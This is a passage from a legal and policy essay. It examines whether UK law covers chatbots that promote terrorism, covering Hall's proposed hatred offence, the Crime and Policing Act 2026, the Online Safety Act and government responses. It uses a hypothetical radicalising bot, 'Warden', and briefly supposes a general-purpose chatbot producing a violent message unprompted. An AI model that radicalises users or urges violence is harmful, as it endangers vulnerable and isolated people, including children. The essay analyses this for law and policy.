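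Developers overseas are a bigger problem. Hall accepted that many would be out of reach, and that a law wide enough to cover them might criminalise foreigners for what they do at home. In his October 2024 speech he had noted that the US constitution puts the merits of free speech above its harmful consequences. The annex borrows a test from David Goddard, a New Zealand judge, who asks lawmakers to imagine that a new law has gone wrong and work out why. Hall thought that if the new offence failed, the most likely reasons would be that nobody could enforce it or that it had scared off researchers and investors. Even in Britain he expected few prosecutions, since anyone running a terrorist bot farm would probably be committing other terrorism offences.

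Hall nevertheless saw value in a "powerful signal to tech companies" that terrorist chatbots should not be available to the public. The signal could have legal force through the Online Safety Act, which defines terrorism content by reference to existing terrorism offences. If those offences do not cover a chatbot's output, platforms may have no duty to treat it as terrorism content. That is a reason to create a new terrorism offence, but Hall recommended a hatred offence, which would not change the definition of terrorism content.

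Hall preferred it partly because of fair labelling, the principle that the name of a crime should match what the offender did. A terrorism conviction brings stricter rules on release from prison and supervision afterwards. Hall wanted to reserve these for people who need special risk management, which a teenager who builds a racist chatbot may not. He similarly thought that people should very rarely be labelled terrorists for failing to act, which seems to rule out an offence of failing to stop a model producing terrorist content.

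### Free expression

Hall said that free expression should give lawmakers "major pause for thought", because words, unlike actions, are generally outside the criminal law. He conceded that machine-made text may have less intrinsic value than a person's own words, but AI also helps people with poor literacy deal with officials and lets people read material in languages they do not know. He therefore again argued for keeping any new offence narrow.

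The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R v ABJ* (2026) suggests how judges might treat a challenge. The court unanimously held that section 12(1A) of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, which punishes recklessly expressing support for a proscribed organisation, is a proportionate limit on free expression, and that trial courts need not assess proportionality in each case. In *On ABJ*, Tomkins (2026) found this unsurprising because appeal courts had already upheld the neighbouring offences of inviting support for a banned group and displaying its symbols.

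The ruling only partly helps Hall's proposal. The judges relied on evidence given to Parliament that people encouraged by the words of others posed a real risk of attacks. They also relied on section 12(1A) being limited to organisations that ministers and Parliament have agreed to ban. An offence of making hateful chatbots would not be limited in this way, and Hall had much less evidence.

Hall seems to have become more willing to restrict speech. In 2023 he warned against tightening the law on glorifying terrorism, but in his March 2026 note on internet regulation he complained of a "free speech absolutism" that objects to every online restriction. Lownie (2026) reports in *UK terror watchdog* that at a London festival in October 2026 Hall described himself as "less tolerant of free speech than perhaps many of you", because some speech was being used to undermine democracy in ways that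 lead to terrorism. He was talking about hostile states such as Russia and Iran, so the remark does not show that he had changed his mind about chatbots.

### Legislating before the harm

The most serious objection is the lack of evidence. Despite the gap he had found, Hall saw "little evidence that new laws are needed to address an existing problem". He knew of only one case worldwide, Chail's, in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack plan. His position was considerably more cautious than in January 2024, when he had called for new laws.

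Hall still thought "getting ahead of the curve" might be beneficial. The internet had changed terrorism years before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, and it had revealed many isolated people, including children, who might be especially vulnerable to a patient and friendly chatbot. At the least, he wanted lawmakers to work out what an offence would look like in case they needed one. This is a better argument for drafting an offence than for enacting it.

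Hall also writes that terrorist chatbots are "available off the shelf", and later that he is unaware of any designed for terrorist radicalisation. These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if the available bots are jokes or experiments that happen to promote terrorism when asked. An offence based on design would then miss the bots that alarmed him, even though a lonely user may be persuaded by a bot acting as a recruiter, whatever its maker intended.

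Parliament has meanwhile created an offence covering AI tools in another field. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes a program or an online service. People charged with possessing or supplying one have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Further defences cover crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom. The offence was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent, and the official online text still marked it as prospective in late August 2026.

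The section shows that Parliament can define an offence by what a model is made for without obviously endangering general-purpose AI. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, the section is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. Ministers also had evidence, of a kind Hall lacked, that offenders were already training and selling these models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks abuse images, had found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

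Section 99 of the same Act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offences in October 2026. Child abuse images are a particularly easy case for an offence aimed at tools, because the law already bans the images themselves, so a court can largely judge a generator by what it is built to produce. Warden's output is harder to judge, since the same sentence may be a threat, a quotation or a joke depending on how and to whom it is addressed. A hatred offence would also need defences for researchers who build extremist bots to study them, as Hall did.

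## The official response and the end of Hall's term, December 2025 to December 2026

The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, replied to Hall's July 2025 report on 11 December 2025. She accepted seven of his ten recommendations, accepted two in part and rejected one. Her letter, the Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025), covers generative AI in a single paragraph. Mahmood noted Hall's conclusion that existing terrorism law, alongside the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, "generally provides sufficient coverage" where people intend to use generative AI for terrorism. She recognised "some practical challenges" in applying terrorism law to "upstream" actors such as AI developers and data engineers. Her department was already considering how to legislate against these risks "as part of wider AI legislative plans", and she agreed to include his recommendation in that work.

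Hall had only asked the government to consider legislating, so Mahmood could accept the recommendation without promising to create an offence. Hall listed it as "ACCEPTED" in an annex to his next annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026). He was more careful in the main text, where he wrote that the government had agreed to look at whether to consider a law on stirring up racial hatred that would cover people who create and spread specially trained terrorist chatbots. Mahmood did not mention hatred in her letter, which also makes Hall sound more satisfied with the law than he was. Warden's builder is hard to prosecute partly for practical reasons, but also because, on Hall's analysis, much of what he does is not an offence.

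Ministers left terrorist chatbots to the wider AI plans, although the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, would have been a suitable place to deal with them. Mahmood listed several of Hall's earlier recommendations that the bill would carry out, including new orders to divert young people from terrorism. A year later there was still no AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for one in September 2026, but in December Business Quarter reported, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come first.

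### The same gap in the Online Safety Act

The government moved faster on regulating companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, online services must assess and reduce the risk that people will use them for crime, and remove illegal content. According to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), these duties have applied since March 2025, and services must take proactive measures against "priority offences", which include terrorism. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine companies and ask a court to have a service blocked.

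Since terrorism content must match an existing terrorism offence, a moderator has to consider whether the elements of an offence are present. In a 2022 note on the bill, Hall pointed out that these ordinarily include a mental element (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2022). Section 192 of the Act sets a lower standard than a criminal court would. A company needs only "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element is present, including the mental one, and no reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence. A company can usually make this judgement about an ordinary post, because the wording and the rest of the account give some idea of what the author meant.

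Under section 192, when a bot generates content, the company must consider the conduct and state of mind of the bot's controller, if known, or otherwise of the person it may assume to be in control. Hall pointed out in July 2025 that the Act does not define control. He also said that Ofcom treated bots as tools for posting pre-set content. That approach works for a bot that repeats a fixed slogan, but a chatbot that composes its own replies may have several possible controllers, and perhaps none of them chose the words.

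If Warden told an open channel that the group's enemies should be killed, the platform could treat Warden's builder, its host or the member who prompted it as the controller. If the platform chose the builder, it could reasonably infer from the bot's neo-Nazi recruiter persona that he was at least reckless, which would make the message terrorism content. It could not infer the same about a member who had asked an idle question. The gap is therefore narrower here than in a criminal court, at least for a bot with an obvious purpose. But if a general-purpose chatbot produced the same message unasked, perhaps nobody would have the necessary state of mind, and the platform might have no duty to remove words that would be illegal coming from a person.

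The Act avoids one obstacle that prosecutors face. Hall recorded in his 2022 note that the bill took no account of where the conduct happened. A platform judging Warden's messages therefore does not have to ask whether the builder lives in Leeds or Ohio, as a prosecutor would.

### Chatbots outside the Act

The Act regulates search services and "user-to-user" services, on which people can share content with each other. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), chatbots that search the live internet or let users share content with other users are already within the Act. Those that answer only from their own model and have no sharing function are generally outside it. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a law firm's guide, reports that Ofcom has confirmed this position, but that a chatbot is outside the Act only if it also does not generate pornography.

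These distinctions have little to do with radicalisation. Someone who talks to Warden on a site where users share characters they have made, such as Character.AI, is probably using a regulated service, but if they have the same conversation through the builder's own app, they probably are not. Adding web search to the app could bring it within the Act, although this would not make Warden more effective at recruiting people.

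Extending the Act to every chatbot would not automatically make a company responsible for private radicalisation. Hall thought nobody commits a documentary offence in a closed loop, and content that does not amount to an offence is not terrorism content. Even a regulated company might therefore find nothing illegal in the conversation.

Ministers turned to these unregulated chatbots after a scandal about sexual images rather than terrorism. On 16 February 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026), the government promised to move quickly to bring chatbot providers under the illegal-content duties. Ofcom was by then investigating the use of Grok, the chatbot built into the social media platform X, to create sexualised images and child sexual abuse material. Two weeks later, in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord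 Davies* (2026), the two ministers acknowledged that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI and announced a new clause for the Crime and Policing Bill.

### What Parliament passed

The new clause let the Secretary of State bring unregulated AI services within the Online Safety Act, under a new section 216A, by making regulations that both Houses must approve. It did not itself regulate any chatbot. According to the memorandum, ministers may use the power only to reduce the risks from "illegal AI-generated content" and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

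Help with attacks falls mainly under the second of these purposes. Hall thought the criminal law already covered a user who plans an attack with Warden and a builder who designs it for attackers. Regulations could also require the company to make such help harder to get, even where it had no bad intention and could not be prosecuted.

How the regulations deal with radicalisation depends more on the first purpose, and so on what counts as illegal. If they keep the existing test, a company will still have to attribute a guilty state of mind to somebody, and much of what Warden tells a lone user will remain lawful. Ministers could instead ask whether the words would be illegal if a person had published them to the public. This would close much of the gap for regulatory purposes, but it would require companies to suppress private speech that nobody could be prosecuted for. The memorandum did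 not settle the point.

The regulations could also apply to foreign services that people in the UK can use, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that illegal AI-generated content on them poses a material risk of significant harm to UK users. They could let Ofcom issue notices requiring companies to deal with AI-generated terrorism content. Ministers could exempt some types of service or set a threshold for regulation, which they said would keep the rules proportionate. An exemption for small services would cover many harmless hobby projects, but it might also cover Warden, which one man could run for a few dozen users.

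The amendment would let ministers rewrite any part of the Online Safety Act 2023 to deal with illegal AI-generated material. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quoted a critic who objected to such "wide-ranging powers". The government argued in its memorandum that the technology was changing quickly and that it could not write detailed duties into the bill before consulting and gathering evidence about what worked. This is a reasonable argument for regulations, and it partly answers Hall's worry that Parliament might pass laws that soon became obsolete. It is a weaker argument for leaving the definition of illegal content open, because that definition determines how much speech the rules affect.

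On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords also approved amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to the law firm RPC's article *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The proposed offence resembled the tool-type offence Hall had considered, but on RPC's description it depended on what the chatbot produced. Hall preferred to base the offence on what the program was designed to do, because he wanted to protect the makers of general models.

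The government preferred regulation, and on 14 April MPs rejected the proposals to criminalise developers, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. The bill became law on 29 April. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be brought into scope" of the illegal-content rules.

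Lawyers' accounts of the final Act differ in places. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a new offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, which is hard to reconcile with the vote in April. The firm may have been describing the Lords' version, or the offences concerning tools for child abuse images and fake intimate images. A later compromise may also have added such an offence.

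The government does not seem to have used its new power by the end of 2026. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, written after the bill became law, Stephenson Harwood still expected the change to come through secondary legislation. In October Woodhouse described the Online Safety Act as applying to user-to-user and search services, with no separate category for chatbots. The same month, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. A company whose chatbot is outside the Act has no comparable duty to answer to Ofcom.

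Regulations would not change the criminal law. A company that breached them could face enforcement by Ofcom, but the breach would not make its staff guilty of a terrorism offence. Duties on services would also do little about a programmer who trains Warden and gives the file away, or a user who runs it on his own computer. Regulation is better suited to companies that run commercial companion apps, which have money and a reputation to lose, than to the committed propagandist whom Hall wanted a new offence to deter.

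### Hall's last reports

*The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, published on 29 April 2026, adds little on AI. Hall briefly refers to his earlier analysis of words produced by "entities that are not even human, let alone terrorists", but none of his nine new recommendations concerns AI. His account of the plots and prosecutions of 2024 includes no case in which a chatbot radicalised anyone. This is weak evidence that none did, since private conversations may never come up in court, but the report gave ministers no new reason to act quickly.

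Two other passages bear on his proposals. The first concerns Hizb ut-Tahrir, a global Islamist group that the government banned in January 2024 because of its propaganda. Ministers can ban a group for promoting or encouraging terrorism, including by unlawful glorification. Hall noted that the law does not expressly require the group to know how people might understand its words, and he thought this was arguably too wide. He did not apply the point to chatbots, but it suggests that if a propaganda group used Warden, ministers could ban the group without proving that its members foresaw what the bot would say. Inviting support for the group would then be a crime. A ban would not help against someone who built a bot alone, because an organisation needs more than one person.

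In the second passage Hall warned about terrorist precursor offences "escaping the ranch", a phrase he borrowed from his adviser Clive Walker. These offences punish conduct well before any harm, and he worried that governments would copy them into ordinary criminal law. His example was a bill that adapted the offence of possessing material useful to a terrorist for use against people smugglers. Nobody in that field has a role like the Independent Reviewer's. Hall admitted that he had done something similar himself when he recommended a non-terrorist offence of preparing a mass killing. The warning also applies to his hatred offence, which would punish people for making a program before anyone had used it and, as an ordinary crime, would normally fall outside the reviewer's remit.

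Hall planned to devote his final annual report to the digital side of terrorism, where he thought "slow law lags behind fast tech". He usually gave the Home Secretary a draft in November for publication the following year, and this report does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Any revision of his views on chatbots would most likely appear there.

### The review of section 1

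The government also commissioned Hall to review the section 1 offence of encouragement of terrorism. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Terms of Reference* (June 2026) cover how the police and prosecutors have used the offence since 2006, what evidence a prosecution needs, and why some arrests may not lead to one. They also include whether Parliament should change the offence and how it "can and should operate in the online environment". They do not mention AI, but that wording is broad enough to include chatbots.

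The offence is a fairly small part of terrorism prosecutions. Of the 86 people prosecuted for terrorism-related offences in England and Wales in 2024, Hall counted seven whose main charge was encouragement and 14 whose main charge was dissemination. But changing the mental element could affect chatbot cases considerably. Hall cited the academics Stuart Macdonald and Nuria Lorenzo-Dus, who have argued that encouragement is inherently intentional. If Parliament agreed and removed recklessness from section 1, prosecutors would lose their best argument against somebody who keeps a bot like Warden running in public. If Parliament instead made clear that a person who knowingly operates such a bot publishes its words, it could deal with the public version of Hall's problem without a new offence, though the closed loop would remain outside section 1.

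In late November 2026, the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation still had an invitation to submit views for the review, but no finished report.

### Young users and the missing evidence

Meanwhile, the number of people who might encounter a persuasive chatbot had become very large. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, found that two thirds of adults also used them, and that both children and adults turned to them for companionship. Isolated children were among the users Hall had worried about in 2025.

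Children also account for a growing share of terrorism arrests. Police in Great Britain arrested 39 children in 2024, 16 per cent of the total, compared with ten in 2014. Hall understood from his conversations with counter-terrorism police that the most common profile among these children was internet-based extreme right-wing terrorism. But these figures do not show that chatbots radicalise anyone. Arrests of children reached a record 43 in 2023, when chatbots were much less widely used, and Ofcom's figures measure use, not harm. Together, the figures are a good reason to study private conversations with chatbots, but a much weaker reason to create a terrorism offence.

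### Rupert Jones

Hall's term ended in November 2026. The Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) named his successor, Rupert Jones, a former Upper Tribunal judge who had specialised in national security and the proceeds of crime. Jones took over both of Hall's posts on 23 November. The Home Office paid tribute to Hall, singling out his influence on youth diversion orders and on new powers against organisations linked to hostile states, but did not mention AI. Hall said it was "time for a fresh pair of eyes". Jones promised to have regard to "fairness and effectiveness, liberty and security", but did not say in the announcement whether he would examine chatbots.
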